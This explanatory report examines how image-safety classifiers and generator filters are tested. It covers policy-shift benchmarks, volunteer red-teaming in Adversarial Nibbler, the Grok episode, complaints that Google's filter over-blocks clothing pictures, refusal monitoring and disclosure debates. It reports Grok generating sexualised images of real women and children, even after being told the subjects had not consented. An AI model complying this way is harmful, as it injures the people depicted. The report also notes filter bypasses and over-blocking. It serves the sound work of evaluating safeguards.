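*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether classifiers change their answers when the policy changes. It combines 265 pictures with 28 policies to make 2,000 questions. For example, a picture of a naked body in a medical setting might be acceptable under a policy for medical education but forbidden under one for families. The main score counts a pair of questions about the same picture as correct only if the classifier answers both correctly.

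Random guessing would score 25% on such pairs, because both answers must be right and each has an even chance. A classifier that always gives the same answer for a picture, whatever the policy, would score 0%. ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5% and Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6%, so the policy apparently had very little effect on their answers. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 50.6%.

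The test may be harder for ShieldGemma 2 than ordinary use, because Google trained it to apply one policy at a time and each question from Song and colleagues included seven. Still, a developer who writes a custom policy can't assume that the model will follow it.

Song and colleagues' own classifier scored 72.1%, but they had trained it on pairs of this kind. On policies the classifier hadn't seen, Gemini answered more questions correctly (78.3% against the classifier's 69.9%). The researchers also found that nudity and violence were easier for many models than brands, private information, regulated goods and text inside pictures.

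### Offensive words inside pictures

Early image generators produced mostly illegible writing, but newer ones can put readable words on signs, shirts and posters. An otherwise harmless street scene can therefore contain a slur on a shop sign. A classifier that looks for naked bodies or blood is unlikely to flag it, and the ShieldGemma Team states that its classifier does not cover harm that arises from combining a picture with overlaid text.

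Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, asked five generators for pictures containing offensive words. They then tried MultiHeaded, the old Stable Diffusion filter, and a method in two steps that first reads the words in the picture and then gives them to Detoxify, a classifier for offensive text. The table shows the share of pictures that each one flagged:

| Generator | MultiHeaded | Stable Diffusion filter | Reading the words |
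|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| Infinity | 10% | 31% | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

The Stable Diffusion filter did better than one might expect for a program not designed to read. CLIP, the model behind it, has apparently learned to recognise some written words. The researchers chose words that Detoxify always flagged in the original prompts, so reading the words would probably work less well for offensive language in general.

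Some of the pictures that the third method didn't flag contained a misspelled word that the program couldn't match but a person would recognise. Others may not have contained a legible offensive word. FLUX, the best of the five generators at writing words, had the highest detection rate, and SDXL had the lowest. Without human labels for each picture, the 50% of SDXL pictures that weren't flagged can't be divided into real misses and failed attempts at writing.

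A prompt check would stop many of these requests, because the user has to type the word. But Kumar and colleagues point out that some phrases become offensive only in context. "Yellow fever" on a hospital sign names a disease, but next to a picture of certain people it can be a sexual remark about their ethnicity. The words alone, in the prompt or the picture, wouldn't reveal the offensive meaning, so the filter would have to consider the words and the scene together.

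### When the people who label pictures disagree

Every figure in these tests treats the human labels as correct. Researchers check how far people agree with a measure called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the labellers agreed completely, and 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance. In *UnsafeBench* it was 0.47. Two people labelling at random, in the same proportions as the final safe, unsafe and unusable labels, would agree on about 37% of the pictures, so this kappa means the two labellers agreed on roughly two-thirds. A third person settled the disagreements.

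Qu and colleagues also removed 2,786 pictures that they couldn't label as safe or unsafe, for example because they were blurry. Most of these were generated. An image check in a real service has to classify such pictures, so the test leaves out some of the hardest cases.

In the CERTH study, agreement between participants, measured by kappa, was about 0.85 for sexual content and for violence, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate. All eight participants were Greek, and people from several countries might have agreed less about hate and stereotypes. One picture that divided them showed a rally with British flags. Some participants thought other parts of the scene suggested hostility to outsiders, though the flags alone didn't make it hateful.

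Changing the definition of a harmful picture can greatly alter the results even when the classifier's decisions stay the same. Giakoumoglou and colleagues repeated their analysis with mild pictures counted as safe. The number of sexual pictures fell from 184 to 124, and the recall of OpenAI's tool rose from 30% to 44%, because the tool had flagged 55 of the 124 stronger pictures but only one of the 60 mild ones. More than half of the 234 hateful pictures were mild, and counting them as safe raised Rekognition's recall from 7% to 13%.

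Simple labelling errors can also make a good classifier look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are actually forbidden and a classifier identifies them perfectly, but people mislabel 5% of each group. They would label 140 pictures as forbidden, of which 95 are forbidden and 45 are allowed. The classifier would flag only the 95, so its measured recall would be 68% instead of 100%. Errors of this size could explain a moderate shortfall, but not a recall of 7%.

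### From a product to a generator's own filter

The CERTH study tested OpenAI's separate moderation service. OpenAI's image generator checks pictures with a different model, so the results don't show that the generator lets most sexual pictures through. Likewise, Google's Imagen generator would presumably need other checks even if it used ShieldGemma 2, because Google Cloud lists twelve safety attributes for Imagen and ShieldGemma 2 was built for three policies.

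A generator's built-in image check may receive the prompt as well as the picture, which could help it interpret an ambiguous scene. The company can also choose its own thresholds and test them on pictures from its own generator. The built-in check could therefore be better than a product tested on pictures alone, but outsiders can't measure the difference without access to the built-in check.

Yang, Wu and colleagues uploaded labelled pictures to a hosted service for editing, which comes closer to testing the real filter. But this only tests how the service handles uploads, and the company may apply different rules to pictures its own model makes.

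The product tests are most useful to developers who add one of these classifiers to their own apps. When used to check finished pictures, OpenAI's moderation service is likely to miss many of the milder sexual ones at a threshold of 0.5, and developers can't rely on it to catch hateful ones at all.

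## Evidence from public use: volunteers, complaints and incidents

Researchers chose in advance most of the requests and pictures described so far. People who use image generators for work or fun also come across failures, including some that no researcher thought to test. It is hard to calculate failure rates from their discoveries because nobody planned the requests or kept a full record of the results.

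### Volunteers who looked for failures

*Adversarial Nibbler*, which supplied one of the earlier measurements of the old Stable Diffusion filter, was a public competition. Between July and October 2023, volunteers entered prompts on a website and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. They searched for innocent-looking prompts that led to harmful pictures, and submitted those they found with a description of the harm.

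214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 submitted something. Visits to the competition's website suggest that more than half were in North America and almost none in Africa or Oceania. One participant tried about 7,161 prompts, well over half of all prompts tried, and made about 37% of the submissions. The researchers analysed only a random sample of this person's submissions so that the results would not largely reflect one person's interests.

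Fourteen professional raters then checked the submissions, with five raters for each. They confirmed most of the sexual pictures but almost none of the stereotypes:

| Harm | Reported by volunteers | Seen by at least two of five raters | Seen by at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 792 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 22 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 267 | 214 |
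| Hate symbols, hate groups, harassment | 36 | 14 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 98 | 38 |

The volunteers may still have been right about the stereotypes. The researchers suspect that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that the raters were probably a less varied group than the volunteers. A filter trained on the raters' majority votes would learn almost nothing about this kind of harm.

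The researchers also ran the submissions through a set of unnamed commercial classifiers, five for text and seven for pictures. These were not the generators' own filters, so the results are about automated checks in general. The study reports misses as a share of all submissions: 32.8% for prompts and 9.9% for pictures. As a share of the submissions that people considered unsafe, the misses are larger:

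prompts: 32.8 / (32.8 + 14.8) = 69%

pictures: 9.9 / (9.9 + 60.6) = 14%

The miss rate for prompts was similar across the kinds of harm, but it was highest for content that targeted people's sexual orientation.

Checking prompts alone would have caught few of the unsafe pictures. People rated about 1,070 of the submitted pictures unsafe. Text classifiers had flagged the prompts for only about 215 of these (20%), while image classifiers flagged 86% of the pictures. The competition's rules exaggerate this difference, because volunteers earned points when raters judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. Text classifiers would presumably do better on openly harmful requests.

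### Counting Grok's public pictures

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social media platform X. Users on X can ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and Grok posts the result publicly. Outsiders can therefore collect its pictures in large numbers, which they can't do with pictures made with ChatGPT.

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress or sexualise photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok made more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The counts came from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X.

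The Times analysed 525,000 of the images, all posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out pictures of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that at least 41% were sexualised pictures of women and applied this share to the full nine days:

0.41 × 4.4 million = 1.8 million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. It used AI to help classify them. According to the figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. CCDH scaled both numbers up to the full total:

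12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million = 3.0 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million = 23,300

Each picture in the sample stands for about 231 posted pictures. A different random sample would change the first estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The 95% confidence interval for the second estimate is about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range allows for mistakes in the labels. For example, if 20 of the 101 people classified as children were actually adults, the second estimate would be about 4,600 too high.

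A third group, AI Forensics, looked mostly at the days before the surge. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) used a Google model to label 20,000 pictures and found people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing in 53% of them. A hand check of 100 pictures confirmed the proportions, but a sample that small only narrows the true share to between about 43% and 62%. Bouchaud also found Nazi symbols and Islamic State propaganda, so the filter missed more than sexual content.

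| Source | Pictures examined | Period | What counted | Share | Scaled up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised pictures of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December – 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% | not scaled up |

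These estimates are compatible. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and its definition of "sexualised" included any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. Another researcher, Genevieve Oh, put the share higher, at 85%, according to TechSpot.

Two early hourly counts differ far more. An analysis reported by Bloomberg and summarised in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* found as many as 6,700 sexualised pictures in an hour. The detection company Copyleaks found about one a minute, or 60 an hour, according to Indicator. The two numbers can't be compared because Copyleaks counted only pictures made without consent in the part of the output it was watching, and didn't try to estimate the total.

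The larger estimates don't show how many pictures were made without the subject's consent. CCDH's definition covers only what a picture shows, and Musk's bikini picture would probably have met it. But the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes all 3 million pictures as non-consensual. Many undoubtedly were, but CCDH's estimate doesn't establish that all were.

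The totals also leave out pictures that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Deletions can reduce a count too if researchers collect posts late. By 15 January, only 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### What xAI changed and what retests found

X's first restriction limited Grok's image generation to paying users. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January, and Nolan (2026) reports that Grok announced it on 9 January. The number of pictures fell sharply, but this was not evidence of a better filter, because a paying user might still have received the same picture as before.

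The filter seems to have changed on 14 January. In *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests*, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported that afternoon that Grok had apparently stopped undressing people in photographs, for both free and paying users. The change was understood to affect the EU and the UK. X announced new measures the same day. In *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, Kapoor (2026) quotes X's statement that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Channels TV (2026) reported that X also promised to block pictures of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" where such pictures are illegal.

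The new block was narrow. In the following week, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of some other close-fitting clothing. The block didn't apply to Grok's app or website.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a direct test of the chatbot. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person in the photograph had not agreed to this. The full article, which NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* carries, gives these results:

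| Dates | Requests | Sexualised pictures made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The share fell by 14 percentage points, but a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time even if nothing had changed. Related requests from the same reporter aren't independent, so the evidence for a change is weaker still. Reuters couldn't tell whether the model, the policy or luck was responsible. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every one of the same or nearly the same prompts, so Grok's filter was clearly more permissive in this test.

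In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. The article doesn't give this number for the ten unsuccessful requests. Even if all ten included a warning, Grok would have complied with 31 of 41 such requests, or 76%, so the warnings didn't reliably stop it, though they may have had some effect.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that these deepfakes were still on Grok's platform. This alone doesn't show that the filter still allowed new ones, because a picture can stay online long after a filter changes. To find out what the filter allowed in June, researchers would need to know when the pictures were made or have sent new requests that month.

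### Complaints about blocked fashion pictures

While journalists were finding pictures that Grok should have refused, some of Google's customers were complaining that its image generator blocked too much. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear business wrote that the generator had recently begun to reject ordinary product pictures. It also rejected text-only requests for swimwear and nightgowns. A second user, who was building a virtual try-on tool, found that office wear and hiking clothes worked but sleepwear and beachwear often failed.

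The first user later started another thread, *Nano Banana Pro*, asking Google to bring the settings closer to what they were before 20 January. Other people joined in, including a swimwear designer who wrote that the filter had even blocked a picture of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle.

These reports make it plausible that the filter changed, since several people described trouble with the same kinds of clothing and one gave an approximate date. Some requests failed without an uploaded photograph, which suggests the problem wasn't limited to edits of real people. The second user's experience provides a rough comparison, because the same tool worked for some clothes and not for others. A researcher could use the reports to decide which requests to test.

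Nobody in the two threads said how many requests they made or how many were refused, so the threads can't show whether the generator refused 10% of swimwear pictures or 90%. People whose pictures came out normally had little reason to post. The same person also started both threads, so they aren't independent. Some replies may concern other filters, such as one about Google's video tool Flow and another about pictures wrongly flagged as showing famous people.

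The cause is just as uncertain. One user guessed that Google was reacting to the Grok case, and the timing is consistent with that, since 20 January was six days after X's announcement. Google could equally have updated the model, changed a threshold or added a rule for some other reason. The generator might also have started drawing more revealing pictures, which an unchanged image check would block.

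### The missing denominator

Evidence from public use usually lacks the denominator of a refusal rate, the total number of requests, and each source leaves out something different:

| Evidence | What people record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' submissions | Harmful pictures that someone searched for | Ordinary use, and harms the volunteers didn't look for |
| Complaints | Blocks that annoyed someone enough to write | Accepted requests, and users who gave up quietly |
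| Public pictures | Pictures that the filter let through | Refused requests, and private or deleted pictures |

If people make N requests of some kind and the filter refuses a share r of them, the number of public pictures is N × (1 − r). Suppose this number drops from 900,000 one week to 90,000 the next. Requests may have fallen from 1,000,000 to 100,000 while the filter kept refusing 10%, or requests may have stayed at 1,000,000 while the refusal rate rose from 10% to 91%. Researchers can't tell from the public pictures alone whether the filter improved or people lost interest. In Grok's case, X restricted access and then changed the filter within a week, so researchers can't easily separate the two effects using daily picture counts.

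Bouchaud nearly had the data to calculate how often Grok refused public requests for pictures. Besides the pictures, AI Forensics collected 50,000 messages that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which requested a picture, but it gathered the messages and pictures separately. Researchers could calculate the refusal rate if they matched each request with Grok's reply. They would need access to the posts, and Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, from researching sexual images on the platform.

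*Adversarial Nibbler* saved every attempt, which is unusual. Volunteers tried about 12,100 different prompts and submitted about 1,240 of them, or 10%. That 10% isn't a failure rate for any generator, because each prompt went to several generators and the volunteers kept revising their prompts until one failed. The earlier tests of over-blocking avoid this problem because their prompts were fixed in advance.

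### Measuring the same filter repeatedly

Researchers could find out whether Google's filter changed by sending it the same set of requests at regular intervals. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built such a system for text, called AI Watchman, and describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They selected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social topics and kept the same version of each, so that later edits couldn't affect the results. Every two weeks, the system asks OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat the articles and records which ones they refuse. It also sends the articles to OpenAI's moderation service every week.

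The system detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. The researchers began with only ten articles per topic, so the first rise was probably about four articles, and the second was two.

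With so few articles, chance matters. Dai, Lurie and colleagues therefore took four articles and sent each to GPT-4.1 another 100 times:

| Article | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 new attempts |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (a control) | not refused | 0 |

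The control shows that GPT-4.1 hadn't started refusing everything. The third row shows why single attempts are unreliable, since the routine check had recorded no refusals for an article that the model now refused three times out of four. The researchers had no matching set of 100 attempts from before the change, but they had the earlier routine checks. If the refusal rate had always been 75%, four acceptances in a row would happen only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴), so they conclude that refusals probably increased.

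A similar test of Nano Banana Pro would need a fixed set of prompts for swimwear and sleepwear, plus controls such as office wear. A researcher would send them through the API every week with the same settings, in fresh conversations, and save the error codes. If refusals rose from 10% to 50% for swimwear and from 2% to 4% for office wear, the rise specific to swimwear would be 40 − 2 = 38 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 20 independent requests on each date, while a rise from 10% to 20% requires about 200.

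The testing has to start before the change. A fashion company that estimated the earlier refusal rate by resending only old prompts that had worked would exaggerate the change. If the filter has always refused each of those prompts 30% of the time, about 30% of them will fail when resent, even though the filter hasn't changed. The company would also need a log of its earlier failures.

Even well-timed tests would show only when the filter changed and by how much, not why. In the week GPT-5 began to refuse the abortion articles, Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. Dai, Lurie and colleagues mention this as a possible reason but say they can only speculate, because OpenAI had announced no policy change.

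## What developers disclose, and the dispute over secrecy

Developers publish some information about their filters, mostly in system cards and API documentation. A system card, or model card, comes out with a new model and describes its risks and safety tests. API documentation lists the settings and error codes programmers should expect.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish

OpenAI describes its filter in the card for Images 2.5 and in a guide for developers. Google spreads this information across a guide to Imagen, a similar page for its Gemini image models, and separate cards such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026).

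| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Checks on the request, uploaded pictures and the finished picture | The same, and Gemini models may also refuse in words |
| Categories | Nine groups in the card's tests, a few broad labels in error messages | 14 with error codes for Imagen, 13 for Gemini images |
| Error codes | One code for all blocks, sometimes with the stage and a label | Different codes for each category, and usually for each stage |
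| Settings | Standard or less restrictive | Strictness, whether people may appear, how much detail a response gives |
| Error rates | Unsafe pictures shown, by category | None in the Flash-Lite Image card |
| Withheld | Internal labels and scores | Scores from some "internal sensitive safety filters" |

Google's lists of forbidden content don't match. The Flash-Lite Image card has six headings: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google Cloud's page for Gemini images has separate codes for violence, vulgarity and celebrities, which aren't headings in the card, but no code for medical advice. Google's policy therefore forbids a poster with false advice about medicines, but the codes don't show whether Google checks for one. It might do so under "Dangerous content" or "Other".

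The Flash-Lite Image card contains 130 scores for picture quality, each with a margin of error, but no figure for safety. It lists the kinds of safety tests Google ran and refers readers to the underlying text model's card for details.

OpenAI's card does give error rates, but not the number of prompts in each category. The percentages are precise enough to work out the smallest numbers that fit:

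| Category | Prompts | Unsafe pictures shown, Images 2.0 | Unsafe pictures shown, Images 2.5 (Sunburst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 4 (2.07%) | 1 (0.52%) |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 9 (1.93%) | 3 (0.64%) |
| Extremism | 39 | 1 (2.56%) | 0 |

If these are the real numbers, the apparent fourfold improvement on sexual content comes from three prompts. For extremism, 39 prompts produced no unsafe pictures, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4%. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in unsafe pictures between the two versions is statistically significant.

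The card has no results for harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether the newer filter blocks more of them. OpenAI's March 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generator did include a figure for over-blocking. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's cards, also lists one for Images 2.6, the current version.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's image models through its Azure cloud and adds rules of its own. It blocks photorealistic pictures of minors by default, according to its guide. Customers can ask for access, and Microsoft automatically approves those on its enterprise tier. A small company and a large one could therefore get different results from the same request for a picture of a school football team. An outsider who didn't know about the rule might mistake the refusal for an error.

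### Which claims outsiders can check

Published error codes make some claims easy to check. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, the developer who wanted a close-up of a man in a sharp suit had named him "John Smith" and received the code 29310472. Google's table assigns this code to the celebrity check on prompts. The name probably caused the block, since several public figures share it. The developer could test this by removing the name. But according to the error message, the service had filtered out all the generated images, which suggests the image check. Only Google could say which is right, but developers can see the contradiction only because the table is public.

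OpenAI's codes are less specific. In *API Issue*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user of GPT Image 2 reports requesting six pictures and getting none. The error gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", as the documentation describes. The user also says the service sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested without explaining why. This is one person's report, but it suggests that the documented fields don't cover partial blocks.

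Other claims vary in how far an outsider can test them:

| Claim | Possible check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's "low" setting filters less | Send the same prompts at both settings and compare refusals |
| Google doesn't filter Imagen's pictures by their health score | Request harmless medical scenes, though a different filter might block some |
| Microsoft blocks realistic pictures of minors by default | Request ordinary scenes, such as a school concert, with and without approval |
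| Images 2.5 showed unsafe pictures for 1.09% of OpenAI's test prompts | None, because the card doesn't include the prompts |
| OpenAI filters sensitive material from its training data | None without access to the data |

Comparisons with an unpublished baseline are also hard to use. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* rates the model's safety as similar to or better than Imagen 3's, which would be true whether both models broke the policy in 1% of tests or in 40%. OpenAI likewise says its check for biological risks in pictures has precision and recall comparable to those of its text checks, but doesn't give the figures.

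Outside tests can supply some of the missing numbers. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results on the T2ISafety test were safe, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. The remaining 48% can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.09%, because the prompts and definitions differed. XSafeAI also concluded that Nano Banana Pro often changes a request to make the picture milder.

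### The case for openness

Rando and colleagues argue that secrecy mainly harms the people who build apps. Someone making a drawing app for children in 2022 might have assumed that Stable Diffusion's filter blocked gore and added no other check. The filter's hidden concepts covered only sex and nudity, so violent pictures would have reached the children.

The release schedule also left little time to discover the gap. Stability AI announced a limited release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to everyone 12 days later. The developers added the filter only three days before the public release.

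The researchers also cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs' 1883 rule that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Modern encryption follows this rule by keeping only the key secret, and users can replace the key. The comparison is imperfect because an image filter has no equivalent of a key, and anyone with a complete copy can experiment on it privately for as long as they like. The rule is therefore a good argument for publishing how a filter works and what it covers, but a weaker one for publishing every number in it.

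Their third concern is censorship. A company could add political concepts to a hidden list, and users would see only unexplained blocks. As evidence that people worried about this, Rando and colleagues cite a 2022 tweet about OpenAI's secrecy over DALL·E by Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, whose own generator came with a hidden list.

That list contained no political concepts, but outsiders could establish this only by recovering it. Users need test results as well as a list, because publishing the list wouldn't have exposed every unfair block. For example, nobody could have predicted from the word "nsfw" that the filter would block pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit.

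### Reasons for keeping details secret

Stable Diffusion's developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accept this as a valid concern but think the disadvantages of secrecy outweigh it. This concern is a weak reason for hiding the whole list, because the developers could have published categories such as "nudity" and put the exact words in a separate file with a warning.

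The documentation passage by natolambert gave a different reason, to make reverse-engineering harder, but that failed once someone tried.

The worry about evasion is more serious for hosted services. When the filter runs on a company's servers, every attempt leaves a record and the company can suspend the account. If the company published the filter's weights, people could practise evading it without being seen. Exact scores would also help them because, unlike a plain refusal, a score shows whether an attempt came closer to succeeding.

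Disclosing categories and average error rates carries much less risk. People can already read what the company forbids in its written policy, and OpenAI's card shows that unsafe pictures got through more often for wrongdoing (2.86%) than for sexual content (0.52%). Secrecy about gaps also hurts honest developers more than it hurts evaders. A person who wants a gory picture can find out with a single request that a filter doesn't block gore, while a developer who wants to be confident that the filter rarely misses such requests has to send hundreds.

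### Partial disclosure

A useful compromise would be for developers to publish three figures for each category: the number of test prompts, the share that led to unsafe pictures, and the share of similar but harmless prompts that the filter refused. OpenAI has reported both kinds of error in its system cards at different times, so this wouldn't require a new method.

Companies' own figures still need independent checks. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives results on internal and external test pictures. Because Google also released the classifier, other researchers could run it on their own pictures, and they found much lower scores. If Google had published only its results, developers would have had a far too favourable impression of it.

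OpenAI is similarly more open about its free moderation service than about the filter in its image generator. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the service returns scores, so developers can compare them with their own labelled pictures and choose a threshold, which they can't do with the built-in filter.

Some material has to stay secret, such as the lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, that companies use to find known child abuse pictures. Companies compare the hash of each upload with the hashes on a list. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* names several suppliers of these lists, including the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that offers a matching service to eligible small businesses. The suppliers control access to the lists, but developers can know that the check exists and how it works.

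New pictures have no known hash, so companies also use classifiers. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercial ones and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests, partly because customers have few alternatives. It calls for model cards that report, among other things, how well each classifier works on photographs and on AI-generated pictures.

A recent example is OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images, which could reduce the number of pictures that people have to review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as OpenAI's existing system, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The pictures it flagged were about twice as likely to be abusive, which follows from the 48% reduction. If the old system flags 100 pictures and the new one flags 52 with the same number of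 correct flags, the new one's precision is 100/52, or about 1.9, times as high.

El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that reviewers confirmed 72% of the new tool's flags on pictures from real use. If the 48% reduction applies to the same pictures, the old tool's precision was about 37%. The new tool would save reviewers a lot of work, but none of these figures gives its recall, because both tools may miss the same abusive pictures.

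OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. A similar arrangement for image generators could let approved researchers see blocked pictures and internal scores, so they could measure false positives directly. However, a company could choose friendly researchers or restrict what they publish. This risk would be smaller if an independent body selected the researchers and they had a guaranteed right to publish error rates.

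Rando and colleagues recommend that every developer of a popular model name a contact for reports of flaws and maintain a public list of known failures, as software companies do for security holes. They reported their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and to the people who had added the model to Hugging Face's library, who agreed that the filter was far from perfect.

The security company Mindgard followed a similar procedure with OpenAI. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports a way to get past ChatGPT's safeguards and produce sexualised pictures of real and invented people. Mindgard found the flaw on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published its notice on 19 February. The timeline has no entry for a reply or a repair, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw by then. Publishing the details of a flaw carries a longer-lasting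 risk when the filter is downloadable, because old copies stay in use after a repair, whereas a company can repair a hosted filter for all its users at once.

### What limits outside testing

Researchers who find something the filter misses have usually broken the service's rules. Google's policy for its image models, for example, prohibits generating hate speech and sexually explicit pictures, so a researcher who shows that the filter lets them through has violated the policy.

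Companies may respond by closing the researcher's account, as OpenAI does with some users over biological risks. OpenAI also encourages app developers to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a code that distinguishes users without naming them. This helps OpenAI trace repeated misuse to one person, but an auditor who sends hundreds of forbidden prompts may look like an abuser.

A suspension can also distort the measurements. If a company blocks an account after the 60th of 100 prompts and the researcher counts the other 40 as refusals, the measured refusal rate will be too high. Researchers should record account warnings separately and leave any prompts sent after a suspension out of the calculation.

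Criminal law is the obstacle to testing filters for child sexual abuse material. Many countries, including the UK and the US, make it a crime to create or possess realistic images of this kind, even if a computer generated them. Wanting to test a filter doesn't make it lawful. OpenAI bans users who try to generate such images and reports the attempts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which handles these reports in the US. Under measures announced in November 2026, ChatGPT also deletes the flagged conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to a closed account and a report to the police.

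Outsiders therefore can't lawfully measure how often an image generator produces this material. They can study over-blocking with ordinary family scenes and check whether a company describes its safeguards and publishes error rates. To learn what the filter misses, the public depends on the company and on organisations legally authorised to handle such images.

### Safe harbours, authorised testing and the EU ban

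Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. These promises would be voluntary, so they would protect researchers only at companies that adopt them. A company also can't waive criminal law, so no such promise would permit anyone to generate child abuse images.

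The UK government addressed that problem in November 2025 by proposing an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether a model can produce child abuse images. Such testing would become lawful only after the legislation took effect, and researchers without their own authorisation would still be breaking the law.

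The EU has instead banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The bans are part of revised AI rules that took effect on 27 July 2026, and they apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They give companies a strong reason to find what their filters miss before someone else does, but they don't in themselves give outside researchers permission to test for it.
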